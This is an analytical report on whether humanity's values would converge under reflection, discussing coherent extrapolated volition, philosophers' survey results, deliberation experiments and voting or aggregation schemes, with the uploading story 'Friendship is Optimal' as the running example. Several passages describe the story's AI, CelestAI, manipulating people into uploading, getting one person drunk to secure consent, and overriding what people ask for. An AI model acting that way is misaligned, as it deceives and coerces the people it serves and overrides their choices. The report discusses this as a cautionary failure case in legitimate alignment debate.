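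Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI's values would drift seems to apply to people as well. Failed predictions can correct a mind's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its wrong goals. Human minds are also messy, and how they settle their inner conflicts depends on small details. Carlsmith grants that people start closer to one another than to an AI, but he calls the idea that this will bring their values together a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

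Carlsmith suspects that the assumptions leading to the bleak conclusion that everyone else is a monster need revising. If every small difference in values were fatal, he points out, people could trust nobody except themselves, and not even themselves for long, since reading a book or falling in love might change them slightly. He thinks plenty of people with such power would produce something far better than paperclips.

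A participant in a forum discussion of AI risk raised the same doubt using the example of their best friend. The friend's values differed slightly from their own, but they thought it would turn out pretty well if the friend became superintelligent. Someone replied by quoting Yudkowsky's point that dialling nine of a telephone number's ten digits correctly does not connect you to somebody who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. The participant asked whether a best friend was a 90 percent or a 99.9 percent match, and whether either was enough.

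The quoted passage also described aliens who share almost all human values but are much less prone to boredom, and who spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixels. Yudkowsky meant this as an example of a future that had lost nearly everything. The participant thought it sounded pretty good, and said they were the expert on their own values. If they would still like that future after reflection, they and Yudkowsky disagree about final values. But the participant may not have pictured the future in enough detail, or Yudkowsky may put too much weight on novelty.

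Someone else suggested that values are more like a phone book than a phone number, since a book that has lost one entry in ten is still 90 percent intact. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each fully present (1) or missing (0), and one is missing.

If value is the average of the ingredients: (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9

If value is their product: 1⁹ × 0 = 0

Losing a single ingredient ruins everything only under the second rule. Friends who share all ten ingredients can still weight them differently, and a very powerful friend might spend every resource on a favourite. Suppose each unit of resources spent on art gives you 11 points of value and each unit spent on sport gives you 10, while your friend's scores are reversed. If your friend devotes the whole universe to sport, you still get 10/11, or about 91 percent, of the most value you could have had.

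A small difference in values can matter a great deal if each person thinks the other's favourite thing is almost worthless. Two people might both want to fill the universe with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of the best experience. If each saw the other's version as a pointless imitation, a universe filled with one version would be almost worthless to the person who wanted the other. Fragility between people therefore depends on how quickly a world loses value for one person as it moves from their ideal towards someone else's.

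### How much people would have to agree on

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a future may lose value very quickly as it departs from the ideal. They start from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People who agree on nine questions and disagree on the tenth might therefore each regard the other's ideal as a terrible waste. People can still reach a narrow target, but they have to aim at the same one. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, and engineers built aeroplanes because they were aiming at one that could.

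If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, people who reflect have something to converge on. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the truth might be very strange, and that people might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it for fear of having to change. If there are no such truths, people's goals can stay closer to what they already want, but nothing guides them all to the same goals. To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these "free parameters" because consistency and factual knowledge don't settle them.

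If two people had an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions after reflection, and their answers were independent, they would have only about an 11 percent chance of agreeing on all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). These figures are invented, and the answers would not be independent, because agreeing about the nature of pleasure probably makes two people more likely to agree about which experiences are best. A defender of convergence can also argue that people do not need to agree on all ten questions, because a future that gets eight of them right could still be excellent.

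MacAskill has become more hopeful about the future as a whole. In an earlier book, he estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now estimates 5 to 10 percent, after also considering that groups that never agree might still trade with each other.

### Whether people would follow their own reflection

Even if people's idealized values agreed, people might ignore those values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy the present. Like politicians, people may also want advisers who help them pursue the views they already have. And an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection might fail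 completely if they heard it now, much as an explanation of online privacy would fail with a Sumerian priest.

Wealth may not make people follow their ideals either. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, raised a related concern in *Morality is Scary* (2021). Dai worried that many AI researchers assume other people, like themselves and the moral philosophers they read, suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to correct their views. Dai suggested that for many people, morality has more to do with status games, in which they gain standing by following and promoting their group's rules. Someone who plays such a game well may not want to find out whether the rules are right,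 and may use a powerful AI to defend them.

CEV would avoid part of this problem, because the AI would work out what people would want without needing them to think it through. But Yudkowsky also wanted it to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, and some might wish to protect their group's beliefs from questioning. If the AI respected that wish, their values might never converge with anyone else's. If it overrode the wish, they could fairly say that the extrapolated person no longer represented them.

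Work on AI often relies on an unstated belief that reflection leads to agreement. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues named this belief the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that, under ideal conditions, rational agents who kept talking would eventually arrive at a single ethics. Leibo and colleagues call the axiom optional and doubtful, and propose that AI designers treat lasting disagreement as the normal case.

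If engineers can build acceptable systems without relying on convergence, they have a good practical reason not to bet on it, but people's values might still converge after reflection. CEV also requires less agreement than the axiom assumes, since it could work if people agreed on a few points but never shared a single ethics. Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that liberal societies already expect people with different values only to respect certain boundaries, not to agree.

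### Where reader verdicts bear on the argument

The case for convergence requires that reflection leave only small differences and that the various reasonable ways of reflecting lead to much the same result. The case for lasting divergence needs only one surviving difference, as long as it affects a choice that people have to make together. Divergence is therefore easier to defend in general, but this doesn't show that the disagreement over Equestria would survive reflection.

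Readers' verdicts are most directly evidence about the values people hold before reflection. If readers agreed about uploading, the plot and the baseline but still reached different verdicts, that would count against the claim that shared psychology leaves people little to disagree about. It would not refute the claim that reflection can bring their values together.

The verdicts are also a little evidence about the fragility of value. A reader who thinks Equestria is hell but better than today would lose something, though perhaps not everything, if the enthusiasts got their way, while someone who thinks uploaded people are dead would lose nearly everything. A survey could measure these losses by asking readers how much of the best possible future they think Equestria achieves.

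No number of Goodreads reviews could show whether Smith is right about what a reason is, whether a person has only one set of idealized values, or which procedure would reveal those values. The reviews also don't show which way people's views move when they think for longer. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people as they learn more, hear the other side and decide whether to change their minds.

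## Surveys and deliberation studies

Nobody seems to have followed readers of either story in this way, but two other groups give a rough idea of what reflection does. The first is professional philosophers, who have spent years on some of the questions that divide the readers. The second is ordinary people who took part in experiments where they learned about a dispute and discussed it with people on the other side.

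### What philosophers think

In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers answered a long questionnaire from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Six of the questions in its *Survey Results* are close to what readers of the two stories disagree about. The percentages count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
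| Would you enter the experience machine? | No 77%, yes 13% | 1,642 |
| If a digital emulation replaces your brain, do you survive? | Death 54%, survival 27% | 1,016 |
| If a teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter, do you survive? | Death 40%, survival 35% | 1,575 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 45%, no 41% | 1,113 |
| What does well-being consist of? | Objective list 53%, getting what you want 19%, pleasant experience 13% | 967 |
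| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 1,741 |

The philosophers came closest to agreement on the experience machine. Of those who answered yes or no, about 15 percent would enter, close to the 16 percent of Weijers's students who accepted Nozick's original offer. Years of study may therefore change few people's answers. But the philosophers answered a one-line question, and many had probably learned Nozick's argument as students.

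A majority of the philosophers surveyed think that uploading kills the person. They are split much more evenly over the teletransporter, which also produces someone with the same memories, so some of them probably object more to the computer than to the copying. These philosophers know the arguments and still disagree, which is some evidence that readers would too, even after much more thought. The results don't show how philosophers would judge Equestria, since someone who thinks uploading is death could still think the copies have wonderful lives.

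The result on immortality depends on who is counted. Each philosopher had to answer 50 questions and could volunteer for more. Among everyone who answered the immortality question, slightly more would choose immortality than refuse it. Among those required to answer, 37 percent would choose it and 44 percent would refuse. The volunteers were evidently keener on living forever, and people who choose to read and review a story about uploading may be too.

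No theory of ethics has a majority among the philosophers surveyed. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when the results are good, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person would be like. These camps overlap, since about 15 percent of the philosophers accepted some combination of theories. Readers divide in a similar way over whether CelestAI wronged Lars.

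There is more agreement about well-being. Just over half accept the "objective list" view that things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better whatever the person feels or wants. They may still disagree about what belongs on the list.

Some of these philosophers had also answered 30 of the questions in 2009. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points among them in eleven years. Virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4. Net changes can be small even when many people switch sides, if they switch in opposite directions, but the group shows no sign of settling on one theory.

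However, a career in philosophy doesn't closely approximate idealization. Philosophers tend to stop debating questions they have settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, so a survey that covers only live debates makes them look more divided than they are. They also build careers by defending particular positions, which gives them a reason not to change their minds. On the other hand, shared teachers and reading lists can produce agreement that has little to do with insight.

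The sample is narrow as well. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and four in five belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments. They also had no experience of living for a thousand years or waking up as an upload.

Philosophers also differ on whether to expect convergence. Sixty-two percent accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that there are independent moral truths, which people could converge on. But 70 percent think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, though that question was about belief in general, not values.

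### Policies, procedures and final values

Participants in deliberation experiments often ended up closer together, but the kind of agreement they reached varied. Suppose an enthusiast and a horrified reader spend a month discussing Equestria. They might agree on a policy, such as that an AI should never accept consent from somebody who is drunk, possibly for different reasons. They might also agree on a procedure, such as a referendum on whether to switch CelestAI on, while expecting to vote on opposite sides.

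Neither result would mean that readers agreed on final values. To agree on those, they would have to give similar weight to things like happiness and contact with reality. Convergence requires this kind of agreement, which is the hardest kind to measure.

People can also change their minds without getting any closer to agreement. If the two readers rate Equestria 8 and 3 out of 10 at the start of the month, and 6 and 1 at the end, both have dropped two points but are still five points apart.

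### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met at a Dallas hotel for an experiment called America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). The voters first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a booklet, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the best arguments for and against each proposal.

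From Thursday to Sunday, the participants discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. They also questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They did not vote or try to reach a consensus. At the end, 523 of them rated the proposals again in private. A control group of 844 voters filled in the same questionnaires but did not deliberate.

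Democrats and Republicans began very far apart on 26 of the proposals. After the weekend, their average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Compared with the control group, the change was statistically significant on 20.

The parties got closer mostly by moving in the same direction by different amounts. In the averages that Fishkin and colleagues report, both parties moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, though some of these movements were tiny, and they moved towards each other on only six. Democrats were already against reducing the number of refugees, and their average rating fell from 3.3 to 2.4, while the Republican average fell from 7.1 to 4.7. On a $15 minimum wage, Democrats dropped from 8.3 to 6.3 and Republicans from 3.3 to 2.6.

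This is encouraging for anyone who believes in convergence. People who respond to the same new arguments should tend to move the same way, whereas people who were only being polite would probably have met in the middle. Yudkowsky expects idealization to work like this when a disagreement comes from different guesses about the facts. A slanted booklet or an unusually persuasive expert could have had the same effect. But the voters moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so a general political slant can't explain both shifts.

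Party averages can give a false impression of agreement. Suppose every Democrat rates a proposal 10 and every Republican rates it 0 before the weekend, and afterward half of each party rates it 10 and the other half rates it 0. Both averages are now 5, but as many people are at each extreme as before. In Dallas, at least some individuals did become more moderate. The share of Republicans who gave the strongest possible support to repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, fell from 48 to 22 percent, and the share of Democrats who opposed repeal as strongly as possible fell from 58 to 50 percent.

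These agreements were about policies. Democrats became less supportive of several expensive proposals because they worried about the national debt, and of the minimum wage because the cost of living varies from place to place. Someone can change their mind for such reasons and still care about poor workers as much as before. The experiment therefore shows that information and discussion can remove much political disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the participants' final values got any closer.

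The agreement didn't last either. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months after the weekend, the participants had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining effect disappeared when they were compared with the control group.

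Yet a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. According to *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that studies democracy, participants were also more likely to follow the campaign and to think their political opinions mattered.

It is hard to say whether people's answers on the last day in Dallas or those from the following July are the better guide to their idealized values. Fishkin and colleagues favour the first, because the arguments were fresh. Afterwards, memories faded and people went back to their usual friends and news. CEV would also use the views people hold when they have the arguments in mind. But if a few months at home can undo a change, some of that change may have come from the company and atmosphere in Dallas. Longer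 reflection might have strengthened the new opinions or reversed them.

### Statements that a group can endorse

In experiments for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as a mediator and help small groups of people in the UK reach agreement, which the voters in Dallas did not have to do. The topics included Brexit, immigration and universal childcare.

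Tessler and colleagues called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each person writes down an opinion, and the system drafts a statement for the whole group. The participants criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval ratings.

Tessler and colleagues' experiments had 5,734 participants. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a modest advantage over the 50 percent that would show no preference. More important for convergence, groups were less divided after the AI had mediated, while groups that only shared their opinions were not. The same thing happened in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the UK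 population.

Members of a group did move closer together in this case, but perhaps only because the minority gave way. Participants thought the AI was better than human mediators at presenting the majority's position, but no better at including the minority's. If minorities tend to give way, a group's final position will depend on who happened to be in it.

If values converge, different groups should reach similar conclusions. Researchers could check this by giving many groups the same question. Suppose a hundred people discuss Equestria in twenty groups of five, and eleven groups end up agreeing that it is paradise while nine end up agreeing that it is horror. Every group has reached agreement, but the hundred people are still split 55 to 45.

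A shared statement can also leave the main dispute unresolved. For readers of *Friendship is Optimal*, the system might write that nobody should have to upload and that an AI should help people who refuse. Most enthusiasts and most horrified readers could agree with this and still disagree about whether life in Equestria is good. Because the system was trained to write statements that people approve of, it may tend to avoid the most divisive point. The reduction in disagreement was also measured just after the discussion, when opinions in Dallas had looked closer too.

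There is little other evidence to compare this with. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay, finds that relatively few empirical studies have tested how well language models help people deliberate.

### Which of two values is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to study values more directly. They recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three messages and considered how a chatbot should respond. One was from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do. Another was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

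OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interviewed the participants. When somebody began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" describing what mattered to them in such choices, and they could edit the card until they were happy with it. Klingefjord and colleagues left out anything people cared about only as a means to something else, so the cards come close to what this report calls final values.

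GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that situation. They call the resulting map, which joins 85 values with 100 of these judgments, a moral graph.

The judgments were almost free of contradiction, with only one small cycle, in which following the judgments from one value to the next leads back to the first. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the graph covers fewer than 3 percent of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values. The researchers also left out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4 percent of the time.

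Even so, people with different politics often agreed about which value was wiser, including on abortion. Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent thought its position was fair, so most people evidently accepted the result even when their own value had not come out on top.

These people were judging how a chatbot should give advice, which is easier to agree on than what is right. Two people can disagree about whether abortion is wrong and both want the chatbot to help the girl think it through for herself. Similarly, both kinds of reader might want an AI to help Síofra decide for herself whether to emigrate, but they would still disagree about what should happen to the rest of the universe.

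Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally convincing stories in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If participants approved of those too, they would be responding to the storytelling.

Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. They approved of changes in fictional people, which doesn't show that they would make the same changes themselves or still approve a year later. Klingefjord and colleagues also say they don't yet know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The experiments in Dallas and the UK don't cover such countries either.

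### Agreeing on how to decide

In three surveys, people said they disagreed about moral questions but were often willing to let a process such as democracy settle them. In the third survey, run before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States how a very capable AI should decide what to do.

The participants considered a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each, they rated five ways of choosing the AI's instructions. The company that made the AI could choose them, or the instructions could reflect the values of whoever was using it. The AI could ask a wide range of people what they prefer. It could do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Or it could consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believed would be best for society.

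Letting the company choose was unpopular in every case. Following the users' own values was popular for the assistant and the robot but unpopular for the government adviser, whose decisions would affect everyone else. The most popular option overall was for the AI to seek the best outcome for society, and options involving reflection were generally more popular than the others. This suggests that many people would accept a powerful AI guided by something other than their own present values.

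But people can easily support "the best outcome for society" without agreeing on what that is. The researchers give the example of religious people from different denominations, who might all be glad to let God settle their disputes because each expects God to take their side. Similarly, an enthusiast for Equestria and a reader who is horrified by it could both choose this option because each expects the best outcome to match their own view.

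A better test would ask people to imagine that the AI has finished reflecting and firmly rejected their view, and then ask whether they still accept its decision. Some would, as people often accept losing an election. But the losing side in an election can usually try again in a few years, while someone who agreed to let an AI decide might never get another chance if it chose Equestria for everyone.

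## What coherent extrapolated volition would do with a split verdict

An AI following CEV would move everyone into Equestria only if enough people's idealized wishes agreed on it. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes how the AI would check for agreement, using measures he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

### How the AI would weigh disagreement

The AI begins by predicting what each person would want after idealization. Yudkowsky names three things that can make this prediction a poor guide. "Spread" is uncertainty about the answer, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be for people today to understand the predicted wish.

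The AI then looks for wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. It needs little agreement to prevent one particular future, because nearly every other future stays open, but a great deal to steer everyone into one. Yudkowsky wanted the process to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Moving everyone into Equestria is a very specific "yes", so it would need much more agreement than a decision to rule Equestria out.

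Where predictions diverge, the AI leaves people's options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky weakened these rules before he finished the paper. He had come to see CEV as only a starting process for working out what humanity would like to replace it with. If that process required compromise on everything, people might never agree on how to end the compromise. He therefore suggested that a strong enough majority might rewrite the process entirely. The bias towards "no" would then protect people only if the rewritten version kept it.

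### Three versions of the split

Suppose the split disappears under idealization. If nearly everyone would reject moving humanity into Equestria, the AI prevents it, including by stopping anyone else from building CelestAI. If nearly everyone would approve, the AI could go ahead without their present consent, as long as their reasons were not too distant from anything people understand now.

Agreement that Equestria is good would not be enough to justify building it, since people could all think so and still want everyone to be free to stay out. They would also have to prefer it to every other world the AI could build. CelestAI's goal includes ponies because Hasbro commissioned a pony game, and it would be odd if humanity's idealized values also required them. Yudkowsky imagined a world with a few background rules that anyone could learn, in which the AI did not optimize every detail of people's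 lives. Full convergence would therefore be more likely to produce something that kept Equestria's advantages and made the ponies optional.

Suppose the split persists, but everyone ranks Equestria above extinction. The AI has a clear instruction to prevent extinction, so it would stop something like the plague that fixes every face in a smile, but it has no instruction to move anyone to Equestria. The shared preference would justify moving people only if Equestria and extinction were the only two options, and an AI that can keep people alive on Earth has others. If there were no others, the AI could move everybody, including the readers who think Equestria would be hell.

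Arbital gives a rule of thumb for helping two people who want different juice when there can be only one kind. The helper should look for a juice that both like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, perhaps tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. The coin toss can't settle the disagreement over Equestria, because it only works if the loser doesn't much mind the result, and some readers think Equestria is hell.

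Some people might not prefer Equestria to extinction. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of coherent extrapolated volition, suggests that a universe of paperclips might contain far less suffering than one guided by humanity's extrapolated values. A few people with this view would not stop the AI from preventing extinction, because the proposal doesn't require unanimity.

Finally, suppose that 90 percent of people would mildly favour moving everyone and 10 percent would strongly oppose it. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but a crude one with invented numbers shows how his rules fit together. Let each supporter's wish have a strength of 2 and each opponent's a strength of 10, and count opposition double because blocking an action should be easier than starting one.

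Support: 90 × 2 = 180

Opposition: 10 × 10 × 2 = 200

The AI leaves people where they are. Without the doubling, the opposition would score only 100 and everybody would go to Equestria. The minority's safety depends on how much weight the programmers give a "no".

The AI might still let the 90 percent go by themselves. Sarma (2017) points out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. Letting the 90 percent go would satisfy opponents who only want to stay out, but not those who think that uploading kills people or that nobody should create ponies to suit someone else's life.

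Arbital predicts that a small group that cared a lot about animals should be able to protect them in the same way, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence. A similar group might save the alien civilisations too, if most people had little use for the extra hardware.

### When strong feelings count for too much

A rule that protects people with strong objections can also give power to fanatics. Arbital cites Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can use most of their influence on whatever matters most to them. In the original version, they bargain as if failure would mean choosing a dictator at random. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note accepting Thomas Cederborg's objection to this.

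Imagine that 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everybody else, the random dictator is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to give the 1 percent all the universe's resources in return for not being tortured, an outcome worth 0 to them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that, as a result, the more harm a person wants to do, the more the others have to offer them. Removing the lottery creates the opposite problem, because a bare majority that agreed about everything could then do whatever it liked to the rest, even if it hardly cared about the result.

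The AI might resolve a split verdict by measuring how strongly people want each future, but it would need a common scale. One method is to rescale everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount, then add them up. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows how one person with unusual preferences could dominate the total. Suppose a fan wants Equestria exactly as Iceman wrote it and considers all other futures equally worthless. If there are N possible futures, the fan's scores are 1 for Equestria and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Rescaling that to 1 makes the gap between Equestria and everything else about √N.

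With 10²⁴ possible futures, the gap is 10¹². If eight billion other people each preferred something else by 4 points on the same scale, their preferences would total only 3.2 × 10¹⁰, so the fan would win. Any other method also needs some way to compare one person's horror with another's delight.

### If the answer is terrible

Yudkowsky did not want to write a list of rights into the starting process, because he thought he would get at least three wrong if he wrote ten. He accepted the risk that 80 percent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. The programmers could switch the AI off before its final launch, but they could not steer it towards an answer they preferred.

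Arbital later proposed a more elaborate safeguard. It concerns a world in which most people, even after idealization, would let anyone create artificial people and hurt them. (CelestAI's ponies designed as victims come close to this.) The AI would work through these steps:

1. It extrapolates everyone's wishes and finds the result.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject that result. If they accept, the AI acts on it.
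3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

If the AI's first result was to upload everyone over a minority's objections, the contributors could reject it only if they found it too horrible to allow. They couldn't ask for a version with better consent rules. People who build powerful AI may also be keener on uploading than most, in which case requiring their approval would do little to protect the minority.

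### The price of acting only on agreement

CEV doesn't need people to agree on everything, because it leaves alone what they disagree about. Enthusiasts and horrified readers don't have to settle what makes a good life before an AI stops a plague. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from CEV and would prefer to decide their own future after that.

If people agree on little, the AI may do little. If it finds no coherent wishes at all, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want, such as one that extrapolates further, but not force an answer. Arbital is less willing to accept failure, arguing that if the process can't even find agreement that people don't want to become paperclips, the programmers have probably defined wanting badly.

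Leaving a question alone also has consequences. Someone who would have flourished in Equestria may grow old and die while the AI waits. Someone else may start building CelestAI, and the AI has to stop them or let them continue. It can't decide which to do from a lack of agreement about Equestria.

The result also depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Arbital would include every living human, even small children and members of tribes who have never heard of AI, but not animals, aliens or the dead. Those left out would matter only as much as living humans, once idealized, cared about them. The reasons are partly practical. "Everyone alive" is a simple rule that people might accept without fighting over it, and those included could decide to extend it.

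The choice of whom to include would matter a great deal in Iceman's story. Butterscotch has a mind, and CelestAI can make as many ponies like her as it wants. If coherent extrapolated volition included them, they could outvote the humans in favour of the world CelestAI designed them to enjoy. Excluding them would deny a say to people with a lot at stake.

A commenter on Arbital doubts that everyone would accept equal weight for each living human. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, so it seems unlikely to win their cooperation.

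How the programmers set up the extrapolation also matters. Yudkowsky recognised that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That condition is little help with Equestria, because readers disagree about whether it is a nice place to live.

### CelestAI as a failed extrapolation

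A critic could argue that Equestria is what a failed CEV would look like to the people inside it. CelestAI models people's minds, works out what would satisfy them, and overrides what they ask for. Nearly everyone who lives in Equestria is glad. If a faulty CEV moved humanity somewhere terrible and adjusted people until they liked it, they would be just as glad and would probably say the AI had understood them perfectly.

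The objection is serious for Yudkowsky because he relied on future regret as a safeguard. He wrote that if people would predictably scream later, "the rules change now". An AI that could keep anyone from screaming would pass that test whatever it did.

The best reply is that approval the AI has produced doesn't count as idealization. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a pill that makes people think it is right to murder twelve-year-olds. Taking the pill wouldn't make the murders right, because what is right for someone depends on extrapolating the mind they had before taking it. Likewise, an AI following CEV should extrapolate from Lars as he was before CelestAI got him drunk, not from the contented pony he became.

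Waiting to see what people think in a thousand years would not work. Arbital points out that the AI would influence their opinions in the meantime. Even without its influence, they might accidentally put themselves in a blissful stupor while trying to modify their brains.

This reply shows why CelestAI's popularity proves little, but someone still has to separate good arguments from manipulation. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* considers testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If it would have, its success is no sign that the conclusion is right. CelestAI does badly on this test, because the methods that got people to upload would presumably have got many of them to agree to something else.

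The test is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. People become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. An argument might work only for one conclusion and still be a trick. An AI carrying out CEV would have to make thousands of such judgments about which influences to include, and if it made them badly, the people it influenced might never find out.

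### A veto for the horrified

Even if CEV worked properly, it could reach an answer that horrifies people now. Yudkowsky thinks some part of a good future is guaranteed to horrify them. One possibility he lists is that everyone will be uploaded "whether they like it or not". He doesn't recommend this, but he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future.

Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI and look at its plans before switching it on. They would be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and might cancel a future much better than their own. But if they virtuously refused to look, a programming mistake could turn their world into paperclips. A veto would therefore sometimes block moral progress and sometimes prevent a disaster, and the people using it might not know which.

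Yudkowsky favours the veto between friends. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friend should accept that, because humans are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. A superintelligence might be much better at working out what people would want, and have no wish to run their lives. Until people can check that this is true, they have the same reason as Fred to insist on their own judgment.

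People also don't have to accept their idealized selves as authorities. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes a friend who worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. A reader who learned that they would love Equestria after a thousand years of reflection could likewise still refuse to go.

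That is a good reason to let readers refuse for themselves, but a weaker reason to let them stop everyone else from accepting. A veto is easiest to defend when the change is compulsory and irreversible, such as destroying every human brain to upload its owner. An AI that wrongly holds back can still act later, though some people may die while they wait, whereas wrongly going ahead may leave nobody to object.

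The veto could also be temporary. A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests idealizing people in small steps, with each step approving the next. If people took these steps in real life, the horrified readers could learn more and think for longer before anyone decided, and the AI wouldn't need to overrule them based on what their idealized selves would want. Yudkowsky similarly expected people to vote directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their idealized wishes. But if CelestAI chooses the steps, they can lead almost anywhere.

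Someone would still have to hold the veto in the meantime. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If readers are as evenly divided as Gwern thought, a judge chosen from them at random would approve Equestria about half the time. If five such judges all had to approve, the chance would fall to about 3 percent (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Choosing only tolerant readers might not help, because there is no evidence that they all agree about Equestria.

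## Alignment targets that do not need agreement

People who never agree about Equestria will still have to share a universe, and perhaps a very powerful AI. Several researchers have proposed alignment targets for that situation. CelestAI uses a simple one, giving different worlds to people who want different lives.

### A world for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides alignment into three tasks: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way everybody can accept, and building an AI that acts on the result. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks the second task is the hardest and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he suggests skipping it. A superintelligent AI would instead create a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's extrapolated values.

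The owner of such a universe could be a king or a slave. They could ask for danger and hardship, or for a button that undoes whatever they regret. Owners could visit one another. Two people who wanted to live together could agree on shared values, though the world would then suit each of them a little less well. Yampolskiy would let them "divorce".

Giving each person their own simulated world avoids some common objections to Equestria. Nobody has to be a pony. Nobody has to upload either, because robots could look after a person's body while they experience the simulation. A reader who thinks uploading kills could still have a world of their own.

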